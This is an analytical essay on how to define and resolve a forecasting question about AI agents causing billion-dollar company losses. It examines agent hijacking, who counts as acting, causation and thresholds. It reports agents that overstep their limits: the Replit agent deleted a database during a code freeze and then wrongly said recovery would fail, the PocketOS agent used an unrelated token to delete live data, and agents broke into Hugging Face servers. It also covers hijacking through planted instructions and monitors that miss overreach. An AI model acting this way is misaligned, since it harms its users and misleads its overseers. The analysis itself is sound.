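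Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers Binance's internal AI tool the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarizes his interview with The Jerusalem Post, in which he said that security experts usually discuss the AI that hackers might use and pay less attention to the AI that their victims already run. The infected installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model.

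This is a good reason to give hijacked agents their own category, but a weaker reason to call the theft an AI accident, because a new element is not necessarily the main cause. If every other step was conventional, a conventional method might also have got the attackers from one engineer's computer to the next, and Segal's list doesn't show how much harder that would have been.

### Two readings of condition 3

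Suppose the tool was an agent and did let the attackers into the two computers. Condition 3 arguably holds, because Binance deployed the agent and the hackers only used it. To deploy something normally means to put it into service, and Binance ran the tool for its own staff's ordinary work. Nobody has suggested that the hackers installed it. On this reading, the exclusion for agents that someone deployed to cause damage would not apply.

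This reading also fits if the question is meant to help a company decide whether to give an agent broad permissions. The company should care about the chance that a thief will take over the agent, because running the agent creates that risk as well as the risk that it will delete a database by mistake.

The opposing reading depends on who directed the tool in this particular run. Binance's staff may have switched it on months earlier, but on October 20 an attacker gave it work from an engineer's computer that the attacker controlled. The engineer did not choose this. The Manifold creator's exclusion also explicitly covers outside hackers. It would be strange to exclude a theft by a hacker who brings an agent but count the same theft by a hacker who uses an agent already there.

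For the Manifold question as written, no is the better answer. Under Condition 3, intent to cause damage is a reason to exclude an incident, and the people who used the tool to get closer to the wallets intended to steal. A defender of the first reading can correctly reply that the two hackers differ in an important way, since only one of them took advantage of the company's decision to run an agent, but that difference is a reason to ask a different question. Still, a resolver who accepted the first reading would not be making an obvious mistake.

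The wording is unsatisfactory because the answer could depend on a technical detail. If the tool ran all day as a background service and the attackers sent it a message, insiders had activated it, but if it started anew whenever someone opened a window, the attackers had activated it. Forecasters have no reason to care about this difference, and Binance might never disclose it.

### Insurance for losses without an attacker

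Cyber insurance developed around hostile use, which the Manifold question excludes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most policies are written for losses caused by a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. An AI agent can cause a loss without any such event, because it may only be using access that the company gave it.

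In the article's example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses, but the agent exploits one instead, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and at first there may be no unauthorized access either. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla AI, says that cyber policies will certainly cover some losses from agents but that cases like this are harder.

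An insurer should find a hijacked agent easier to handle. The Binance case involved thieves, malware and stolen credentials, all familiar from ordinary cyber claims, and the insurer would not need to know whether the internal tool was an agent. QBE, a large insurer, says that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the resulting losses remain within its cyber policies. The case that is hardest to resolve under the Manifold question is therefore fairly routine for an insurer. The worst fit for a traditional cyber policy is an agent that deletes its owner's database by mistake, which the Manifold creator chose as the standard example.

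The Hugging Face break-in is difficult for the insurers of both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, writes that most current policies require an unauthorized human actor or malicious code deployed by one. To Hugging Face, the event looked exactly like a hacking attack, but no human directed it. OpenAI's problem is liability coverage, which usually requires negligence by an identifiable person or organization. Rosanes argues that no existing wording specifies who is liable when an agent acts outside its intended limits. That seems less of an obstacle than Rosanes suggests, since a court could ask whether OpenAI ran the test negligently. Neither company has disclosed a claim, so nobody has tested these arguments.

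Some losses may fall under insurance other than cyber. Li, an actuary, assigns the loss to cyber insurance when an agent leaks its login details, but to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, when an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may also classify a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed as a non-cyber event. Insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, but some are discussing exclusions. Rosanes reports that many US state regulators have approved optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company could therefore have a loss that neither policy covers, if its cyber policy requires an attacker and its liability policy excludes AI.

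A record of cyber insurance claims would include thefts like the one at Binance but could omit an equally large accident that an agent caused by itself. A forecaster who used such a record for the Manifold question would mainly count incidents that the question excludes.

An insurer could avoid some of these difficulties with a policy that covers any action by an AI agent that the owner of the affected system had not authorized, whether or not a person directed it. Hugging Face would be covered, because it never authorized OpenAI's agents to enter its servers. The company whose repair agent exploited a weakness would also be covered, if the agent's instructions allowed only repairs. An authorized purchase that turned out to be foolish would be left to other insurance.

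### Wording for hijacked agents

A forecasting question can define hijacking in a similar way, without relying on the words "activated" and "deployed". The following text could be added to condition 3:

An agent is hijacked if the company started it, or made it available to staff, for a legitimate purpose, and a person outside the company then directed it in order to steal or cause damage. An outsider who uses an employee's computer or password is still an outsider. The agent is hijacked whether the outsider opened a new session, took over an existing one or planted instructions where the agent would read them. Damage from those directions does not count.

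Under this rule, the Binance theft would not count even if the tool was a powerful agent, and nobody would need to find out when its session began. Damage by an agent that followed instructions planted on Moltbook would not count either. The Hugging Face incident would not be a hijacking, because no person directed the agents to attack. If a customer got a support agent to write poems and the agent then crashed the billing system, that would not be a hijacking either, because the customer meant no harm.

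If another company's escaped agents took control of a firm's own agent, the rule would not exclude the resulting damage, because no person would have directed it. Condition 6 would probably exclude it, because the firm's agent would hardly be the primary cause.

Someone who wants to include the risk of hijacking can change the last sentence to say that damage from hijacking counts like any other damage by the company's agents. The other conditions would still apply, so a theft in which the agent played only a small part would not count.

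Asking both versions of the question, a narrow one that excludes hijackings and a broad one that includes them, would be more informative. Every incident that counts under the narrow version also counts under the broad one, so the broad version must have at least as high a probability. If forecasters gave 4% to the narrow version and 6% to the broad one, the 2-percentage-point difference would be the chance that a hijacking qualifies in a year when no other incident does. The total chance of a qualifying hijacking would be slightly higher, because both kinds of incident could happen in the same year.

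## Whether the agent or a human acted

Condition 4 of the Manifold question requires that the agent, not a human, took the action that caused the damage. This can be hard to decide even when nobody disputes the facts, because agents and employees often take turns. For example, an employee sets a task, the agent suggests a command, the employee accepts it, and the agent runs it.

### From instruction to effect

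The freight company's accident can be split into five steps:

1. Instruction: a manager tells the agent to remove duplicate customer records.
2. Proposal: the agent writes a command that would delete the booking database.
3. Approval: an administrator accepts the command, if the company requires this.
4. Execution: the agent or the administrator runs the command.
5. Effect: the database disappears and the company starts losing bookings.

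The Manifold creator counts the agent as having acted only if it ran the command without anyone's approval. It doesn't matter who gave the instruction or proposed the command, or when the effect occurs. If an agent deploys faulty code on Monday and the payment system crashes on Thursday while a clerk is using it, the agent still caused the damage.

*You should forecast the future of AI*, by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), contains about 30 forecasting questions. One, on how many thousand deaths or billion dollars in damage an AI system will cause within three days, uses a different rule, under which the AI system must be the primary cause. Carlini explains this as a matter of who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. If an engineer who knows that the system is fallible reviews the design and signs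 it off, the engineer is at fault. Another user copied the criteria into Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*.

Under condition 4, the collapse would not count even if nobody had checked the design, because people have to build the bridge and so a human carried out the AI system's suggestion. Carlini's rule depends on whether a human reviewed the design, regardless of who carries it out.

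But the fault test and the bridge example can conflict. A court would probably blame an engineering firm for building a bridge from an unchecked design, while in the example the AI system is at fault. Taken literally, an AI system could never be legally at fault, since the law holds people and companies responsible. Carlini's other example, at-fault deaths caused by self-driving cars, suggests a more workable reading, in which a resolver asks whether a human who had done the same thing as the AI system would have been to blame. That works well for an agent that deletes a database against orders, but less well for one that carries out a reckless order.

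### Four test cases

The two rules give the following answers in four common situations:

| Situation | Condition 4 | Carlini's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person merges an agent's code without reading it | The human acted | The AI system is at fault, since nobody reviewed the code |
| A person allows a class of commands in advance, and the agent runs a destructive one | The agent acted, on the better reading | Unclear if giving the permission was careless |
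| A person follows an agent's bad advice | The human acted | Usually the human, if they could have checked the advice |
| An agent deploys its own change without approval | The agent acted | Usually the AI system |

Under condition 4, a person who merges an agent's code (adds it to a project's main version) has approved it, even without reading it. The approval should cover only the code as it was merged. If the agent later changes the code and the changed code causes damage, no human has approved the code that caused it. The same is true if a second agent reviews and merges the code.

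Reading the code does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch a fault either. Fortune (2026) reports an example from David Loker, a vice president at the software company CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the live database. Under Carlini's rule, that quick review could have shifted the blame to the reviewer.

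Users very often give agents permission in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive command-line sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

The Manifold criteria don't mention such permission. If it counted as approval, condition 4 would exclude almost every incident, because condition 3 requires that insiders switched the agent on deliberately, and any such agent has permission to do something. It makes more sense to count only approval of the particular action.

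The developer Alexey Grigorev lost years of records after giving an agent this kind of freedom. According to Tom's Hardware, he was moving a website onto infrastructure that he already used for another site, although Claude had advised against sharing it. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy entire server setups. Its "plan" command lists the proposed changes, and its "apply" command makes them. A commenter in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), started by the user dsr12, quotes Grigorev's admission that he let Claude Code run both "instead of going through the plan manually". He could have approved the changes himself but left that step to the agent, so under condition 4 the agent acted. Tom's Hardware blames poor supervision. If that is right, Grigorev is at fault under Carlini's test, even though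 nobody reviewed the plan.

Amazon says that in a March 2026 accident on its retail website, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Condition 4 excludes this incident. Amazon also says that this was the only one of several recent outages to involve AI tools, and that AI-written code caused none of them. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Even if the original document was right, a resolver would need to know who approved each change.

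The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. Under such a policy, most later accidents with AI-written code would not meet condition 4, whether or not the senior engineers caught any mistakes.

In an accident at Meta, an AI agent and a human both made mistakes. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague had the agent analyze it, and the agent responded without permission. The engineer followed its advice, which exposed a large amount of data to unauthorized colleagues for over two hours. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*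 (2026) attributes the accident to a "rogue AI agent". Under condition 4, however, the human acted, because the agent's response exposed nothing until the engineer followed it.

### When approval is a formality

One objection to condition 4 is that people often approve things without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and a later Anthropic article gives 97%. By themselves, these rates are weak evidence of unthinking approval, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

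An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was making the case for a feature that replaces manual approval. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Still, an accident caused by a tired employee clicking "accept" for the sixtieth time is very similar to one in which the agent asked nobody, yet condition 4 excludes only the first.

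A resolver can check whether someone approved an action much more easily than whether they paid attention. A log can show that an administrator accepted a command at 2:03 p.m., but not that they understood it. The timing sometimes reveals inattention, for example if someone approves 2,000 lines of code in four seconds. Most cases will be less clear, and after a billion-dollar loss the administrator has a strong reason to give an inaccurate account of what happened.

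I therefore lean toward the visible step for a question that strangers bet on, even though Carlini's rule is closer to what people care about.

The question excludes accidents in which a human formally approved the agent's action but had no real control over it. A low probability therefore does not show that a company relying on such approvals has a low risk of an accident.

The criteria could make the visible step explicit with the following wording:

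A human approved an action if, before it took effect, the software displayed the specific command or code to a person and that person accepted it, whether or not they read it. Permission for a class of actions does not count as approval, and neither does acceptance by another AI model.

The word "specific" is there because people and software easily read too much into earlier consent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. When Anthropic tested this model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

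Excluding AI approvers also matters more now because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If agents proposed 1,000 such commands, the testers' results imply that about 864 would get through manual approval, but the resulting damage would not satisfy condition 4 because a human had approved each command. Only about 110 would get through auto mode, but any damage they caused would satisfy the condition. Switching to auto mode could therefore make companies safer while making a yes resolution more likely.

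### How the Agent Incident Registry codes who acted

Kumar and colleagues had to make the same distinction for all 487 records in their registry of publicly disclosed agent events. They gave each record one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records with realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| Human acted on output | 31 of 36 | 86% |
| AI as target | 29 of 69 | 42% |
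| Elicitation only | none of 2 | – |

The registry counts a case as agent action if a system fetches something by itself and no human makes a choice in between. "AI as target" covers cases such as exposed AI systems, and "elicitation only" means that someone only got a model to produce a response. The high share of realized harm in cases where a human acted on output is not surprising, since bad advice that nobody follows rarely makes the news.

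The causal role is debatable in 113 records, including 65 of the 380 where the agent acted. Leaving out all the debatable records lowers the share with realized harm only slightly, from 33% to 32%. When Kumar and colleagues instead reassigned them to make the share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%. For a base rate, the number of harmful events matters more than this share. That number falls from 124 to 100 without the debatable records, so doubts about who acted could remove about a fifth of the cases.

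The registry records autonomy separately, at four levels:

- An assistant responds within an interaction that a user started. The Microsoft 365 Copilot email attack is at this level.
- An approval-gated copilot has an explicit confirmation step for a consequential action or a connection to a tool.
- A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential steps without approval for each, but within a task that a user gave it.
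- A fully autonomous system keeps running without a human check at the time of action. An example is the Remoteli bot, which selected and published posts by itself.

The level of autonomy depends on what the system did in the event, not on how its developer advertised it. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involved realized harm, compared with 24% of those on semi-autonomous systems and 8% at each of the two lower levels. These figures don't show that requiring approval prevents harm, because most records on assistants and copilots come from researchers who reported a weakness before it harmed anyone.

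"Agent acted" is also broader than condition 4. The 336 records include 25 approval-gated copilots, two of them with realized harm. In some of these cases, a human may have approved the action that did the damage. A forecaster who wants to match the Manifold question should check each case.

### The records an investigator needs

A news report rarely includes enough detail to establish who approved what. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data and standing instructions from the developer, contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding information. To find out which of these were at work, an investigator needs three kinds of records:

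- Activity logs contain the prompts, the outside information that the agent read, its written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the times of each. They also cover the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to users and tools.
- System documentation and access include the exact version of the model, its settings and a history of recent changes. A serious incident may also justify access to the model itself, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.
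- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, whose credentials the agent used, which errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before and after.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the less sensitive information, such as the model version and a description of the tools, and that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep the full logs and give them to investigators on request. But when the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. If a company discovers an accident two months later, the logs may no longer exist.

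This framework is meant to explain why an agent failed, which is harder than applying condition 4. For condition 4, the resolver mainly needs the command that did the damage, the account that ran it, and any prompt that a human accepted beforehand. The list has no separate entry for approvals, though they would presumably appear in the scaffolding logs. The agent's written reasoning is less useful here because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

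### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters.

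This case satisfies condition 4 more clearly than any other real case here. The agent had been told to change nothing, and it ran the deletion without human approval. Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a coding task the user had given it.

Humans contributed to the accident too. Replit's platform used the same database for development and for the live app, which SaaStr had not realized. SaaStr says this may have been its own fault. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Replit now connects its agent's sessions to a separate development database. Under condition 4, the use of a shared database doesn't make the deletion a human action. Carlini's fault test is harder to apply, because one could blame Replit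 for the design, but people would certainly blame a human employee who deleted a database after eleven warnings.

The case also shows why a resolver should not rely on an agent's own account. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked. It also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent and discarded the project, the permanent loss would have resulted partly from a human following bad advice, and a resolver would have had to separate that part from the damage done by the deletion.

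### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

The facts are less clear for a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* relies on four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to explore the costs of AWS services.

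Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. One senior employee said that in both this outage and an earlier one, the engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error (misconfigured access controls), not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customers had inquired about it, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. It had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions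 than expected".

Even if Amazon's explanation is correct, it doesn't settle condition 4, because misconfigured permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not who gave the command. In its two statements, Amazon neither denied that Kiro carried out the deletion nor said whether Kiro had asked for authorization and the engineer had accepted. Condition 4 fails if the engineer approved the specific deletion, but if the broad permissions let Kiro proceed without asking, the agent acted.

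The senior employee's statement makes it more likely that nobody approved the deletion, so condition 4 probably holds. The evidence is not strong, because the employees are anonymous and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has a reason to blame the user. Amazon's explanation would matter more under Carlini's rule, because an engineer who had excessive permissions and let an agent work unsupervised could well be at fault. The bridge example still suggests that the AI system would be responsible if nobody had reviewed the deletion.

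The outage occurred in 2025, and nothing suggests that it cost close to $1 billion, so it could not have resolved the Manifold question. In an otherwise identical but larger accident, the answer could depend on a single log entry showing whether the engineer had accepted the command.

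## Whether the action caused the loss, and how large it was

Condition 6 of the Manifold question requires the agent's accident to be the primary cause of the loss, and condition 5 sets the minimum loss. But serious accidents usually have several causes, and the size of a loss depends on what one counts.

### But-for causes

The but-for test counts a factor as a cause if the damage would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for harm). It is a sensible minimum because it rules out cases where the agent made no difference, such as a database that would have failed that afternoon whatever the agent did.

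However, the but-for test counts far too many things as causes. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland, oxygen in the English air and Henry VIII's obesity, but hardly anyone would call these causes. If failures to act count too, the causes also include the lack of help for the Armada from Martian spaceships. Similarly, the but-for causes of any accident with an AI agent include the power supply and the manager who bought the software.

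The answer can also depend on what one imagines would have happened without the action. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor later drowns. If the life preserver had not been destroyed, it might have saved the sailor, but heavy seas might also have destroyed it, or the crew might have thrown it too late.

The but-for test sometimes excludes an obvious cause. If two fires reach a house together and either could have burned it down, removing either one would not have saved the house, so neither is a but-for cause. Courts treat both as causes anyway. A similar problem would arise if an agent deleted a database while a criminal's malware was destroying it. The deletion would be a cause, but it would be hard to call it the primary one. If the agent had finished an hour before the malware arrived, the deletion alone would have caused the loss.

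### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, gave an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. The volume held the live database. To delete it, the agent looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.

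On Crane's account, the damage depended on four factors:

- **The agent's call:** Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.
- **The over-broad token:** PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.
- **The missing confirmation:** Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, without asking anyone.
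- **The backups on the same volume:** They disappeared with the database, and the latest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Each factor was a necessary cause only if whatever replaced it would have prevented the loss. A prompt to type "DELETE" might not have helped, because the agent could have typed the word itself. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. A 48-hour window to undo the deletion, which Railway's website already gave users, would also have worked, because Crane alerted the company within ten minutes.

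Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but the website did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens limited access to one workspace, project or environment. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for that service might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only change domains would have prevented it.

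Losing the ordinary backups mattered less than Crane first thought, because Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had connected with Crane. The loss of the ordinary backups stopped PocketOS from quickly repairing the damage itself, but it did not cause a permanent loss of data. The delay in getting the right help was a fifth necessary factor, since without it the disruption would probably have lasted much less than 30 hours.

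Crane's original post said three months of reservations were gone, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. A damage estimate based on these accounts would have included a loss that Railway reversed soon afterwards. PocketOS still faced disruption and had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, but neither company has said how much these cost.

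### What "primarily" can mean

People who agreed on most of the facts disagreed about which cause mattered most. The OECD monitor's AI-generated explanation attributes the harm to the agent's decision and does not mention the token or the missing confirmation. Techzine considers the infrastructure equally significant. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, while Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. Crane's company had stored the token and Cooper's had built the interface, so each had a reason to emphasize the other's role.

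The agent's share of the loss depends on how we assign responsibility and which factors we list separately. If four factors were each necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the whole loss, so in that sense each was responsible for 100% of it. Dividing responsibility equally would instead give each factor 25%. Listing the failure of Cursor's safeguards as a separate factor would then reduce the agent's share to 20%, although the accident would be the same.

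Florida's law on workplace injuries has defined "major contributing cause" in two ways. The Florida First District Court of Appeal held in *Closet Maid v. Sykes* (2000) that a workplace accident had to contribute more than any other single cause, but didn't have to contribute more than all the others combined. The current law, Florida Statutes' *440.09 Coverage* (2025), requires the accident to be more than 50% responsible for the injury compared with all other causes combined.

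With two causes, these definitions give the same result. In *Pearson v. Paradise Ford*, Van Nortwick describes a worker whose back trouble was 80% due to an accident in 1999 and 20% due to one in 2004. The later accident would not have been the primary cause under either definition. The definitions can differ when there are three or more causes, as there usually are when an agent damages a company. Suppose a resolver gave the PocketOS agent 40% of the responsibility, the token 25%, the missing confirmation 20% and the backups 15%. The agent would have the largest share but less than half, so it would be the primary cause under the 2000 definition but not under the current one.

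The 2000 definition fits the Manifold question better. Under a 50% rule, an accident could stop counting because investigators looked harder and found more contributing factors. A loss should still count if an agent contributed more to it than any other factor, even if the company also made six small mistakes.

Neither definition includes a method for working out the percentages. In the Florida case, an expert supplied them, but the judges still had to decide what they measured. A box fell on a warehouse worker, Wallace Sykes, who then needed back surgery. His surgeon attributed 75% of his condition to an existing spinal disease and 25% to the accident. The judge who first heard the claim nevertheless found that the accident was the major contributing cause of the need for surgery, because Sykes had done manual work for over 20 years without significant back pain. The appeal court considered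 the evidence sufficient for that finding but sent the case back so that the judge could apply the court's new definition. Some of the appeal judges dissented because no witness had called the accident the major cause.

### A test for the primary cause

A better starting point is the distinction between causes and "mere conditions", which *Causation Outside the Law* examines. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts borrow it from everyday judgment. When a dropped match sets fire to a barn, the fire needs both the match and oxygen, but people call the match the cause and the oxygen a condition because the oxygen was already there before the fire.

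For AI agents, the criteria could put this as follows:

The agent's action is the primary cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without that action, the other necessary factors were already in place and had not caused a comparable loss, and no separate event accounts for half or more of the loss. A failure to stop or repair the damage does not count as a separate event.

PocketOS passes because the token, the unprotected interface and the backup arrangement were all in place before the agent started its task, and the database was intact until the agent sent the command. Railway's slow response lengthened the outage, but it was a failure to repair damage the agent had already done. Without the last sentence of the rule, almost any long outage would count as the fault of the people repairing it.

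The rule also applies when people exploit what an agent has done. Even if Binance's internal AI tool was an agent and let the thieves into two computers, the thieves still had to use stolen credentials to take the money. The law usually treats a later, deliberate act of that kind as breaking the chain of causation, so the theft would fail condition 6 even if a resolver accepted it under condition 3.

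This test arguably favors whatever happened last. A token with unlimited access is dangerous whoever uses it, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent's request like one from any other program. An engineer therefore has good reason to replace the token before worrying about the agent. But the Manifold question is about agents, and companies handled passwords carelessly and kept poor backups long before they used agents. A forecaster needs to know how often an agent turns such weaknesses into a large loss.

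Other questions use different causal words. Manifold's question about a loss of control is whether an AI system "directly causes" over $100 million in damages, including economic harm from market disruptions. "Directly" normally refers to how many steps separate the action from the harm, while "primarily" refers to how important the action was. If an agent mistakenly sells shares and starts a panic, most of the damage may come from other investors selling. "Directly causes" seems to exclude that damage, but the mention of market disruptions seems to include it.

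### Three ways to reach the threshold

The three thresholds in condition 5 (a $1 billion loss, bankruptcy, and a 50% fall in market value) represent very different levels of harm to a company.

A loss of $1 billion is 10% of the value of a company worth $10 billion but only 0.025% of the value of one worth $4 trillion. For the largest companies, the $1 billion threshold is therefore by far the easiest to meet, and a mistake that barely affects their annual profit can resolve the question yes.

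Whether a loss bankrupts a company depends on how large it is relative to the company. The Block's *Binance* (2026) compares the October theft from Binance with earlier thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges. Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down, although thieves took far less from it than from Binance. Binance lost about 4.4% of its reserves and needed no outside loan. Most of those reserves back customers' balances, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much of its own money Binance had left, but it helps explain why the exchange could keep operating.

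The criteria do not define "goes bankrupt". The easiest event to check is a formal court filing, including one that lets the company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts. A filing can come months after an accident, and the accident may only have hastened it. If a company was already negotiating with its creditors and an agent's mistake brought the filing forward by a month, the debts would still be the primary cause.

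For a listed company, bankruptcy adds little to the third threshold, because the shares of a firm approaching bankruptcy have usually lost most of their value. It matters more for private companies, which condition 2 values by their latest funding round. If condition 5 does the same, a ruined private company might show no fall in value until it next raised money.

### Measuring a 50% fall

The Manifold creator measures the fall from the company's lowest value earlier in 2026, so the drop needed depends on how much the company's value has risen since that low. If V is the value just before the accident and L is the year's low up to then, the value has to fall to L/2 or less, which is a drop of at least 1 − L/(2V) from V.

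| Value before the accident | Earlier low in 2026 | Highest value that counts | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| $40 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion | 60% |
| $40 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 69% |
| $40 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 75% |

To meet this threshold, a company whose shares are at their low for the year has to lose half its value, and any other company has to lose more. If the shares have doubled since their low, for example, the company has to lose three quarters. The rule also tends to become stricter over the year, since the low can fall in later months but can never rise. A forecaster who looks up how often companies lose half their value would therefore overestimate how often this threshold is met.

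An advantage of the creator's choice is that a company does not count as ruined if excitement doubles its share price and an accident then returns the price to its January level. But two companies can suffer identical accidents and identical percentage falls, and only the one that had done badly beforehand will count.

Market value and share price are not quite the same either. If a company hands a large division to its shareholders as a separate business, its market value falls although the shareholders are no poorer. The criteria also don't specify whether a fall must last until the end of the day. Using closing prices, adjusted for such changes to the company, would avoid most disputes.

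### What to count toward $1 billion

A fall in market value should not count as monetary damage. A company worth $500 billion can easily lose 0.3% of its market value, or $1.5 billion, on a quiet day. If that satisfied the $1 billion threshold, the separate requirement of a 50% fall would be pointless.

Direct losses, such as stolen or destroyed property, repairs and refunds, are the easiest to count. Consequential losses follow from direct ones and include sales the company misses while its systems are down and customers who never return. Manifold's question about AI impersonation counts only realized, direct financial losses and excludes reputational damage, projected losses and legal costs. The company question has no such list, so a resolver has to decide which consequential losses have a "clear objective" value.

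Excluding all lost sales would go too far, because an outage can be very expensive even if it destroys nothing. But companies and reporters can easily overstate lost sales. Suppose an agent disables a retailer's website for ten days, and the site normally sells $150 million of goods a day. The missing revenue is $1.5 billion, which would meet the threshold. But if the retailer keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods and their delivery, it has lost $450 million, which would not meet the threshold. The loss is smaller still if some customers come back and buy the same things later.

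The Binance theft shows how the size of a loss can depend on whether one counts gross or net losses. The thieves took about $6.34 billion. In its first report, Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which would leave a net loss of about $3.5 billion. But Binance cannot necessarily spend money that someone else has frozen. Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for $6.3 Billion Hack but Gives No Timeline* reports that by early December the frozen total was between $2.7 billion and $3 billion, and only about $28 million of it had visibly moved to a wallet linked to Binance. Subtracting only that $28 million leaves a loss of about $6.3 billion.

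The choice between gross and net loss makes no difference for Binance, but it could for a smaller theft. Thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the previous record. If the authorities froze 45% of such a sum, as they did at Binance, the net loss would be $825 million. At that rate, the choice would change the answer for any theft between $1 billion and about $1.8 billion.

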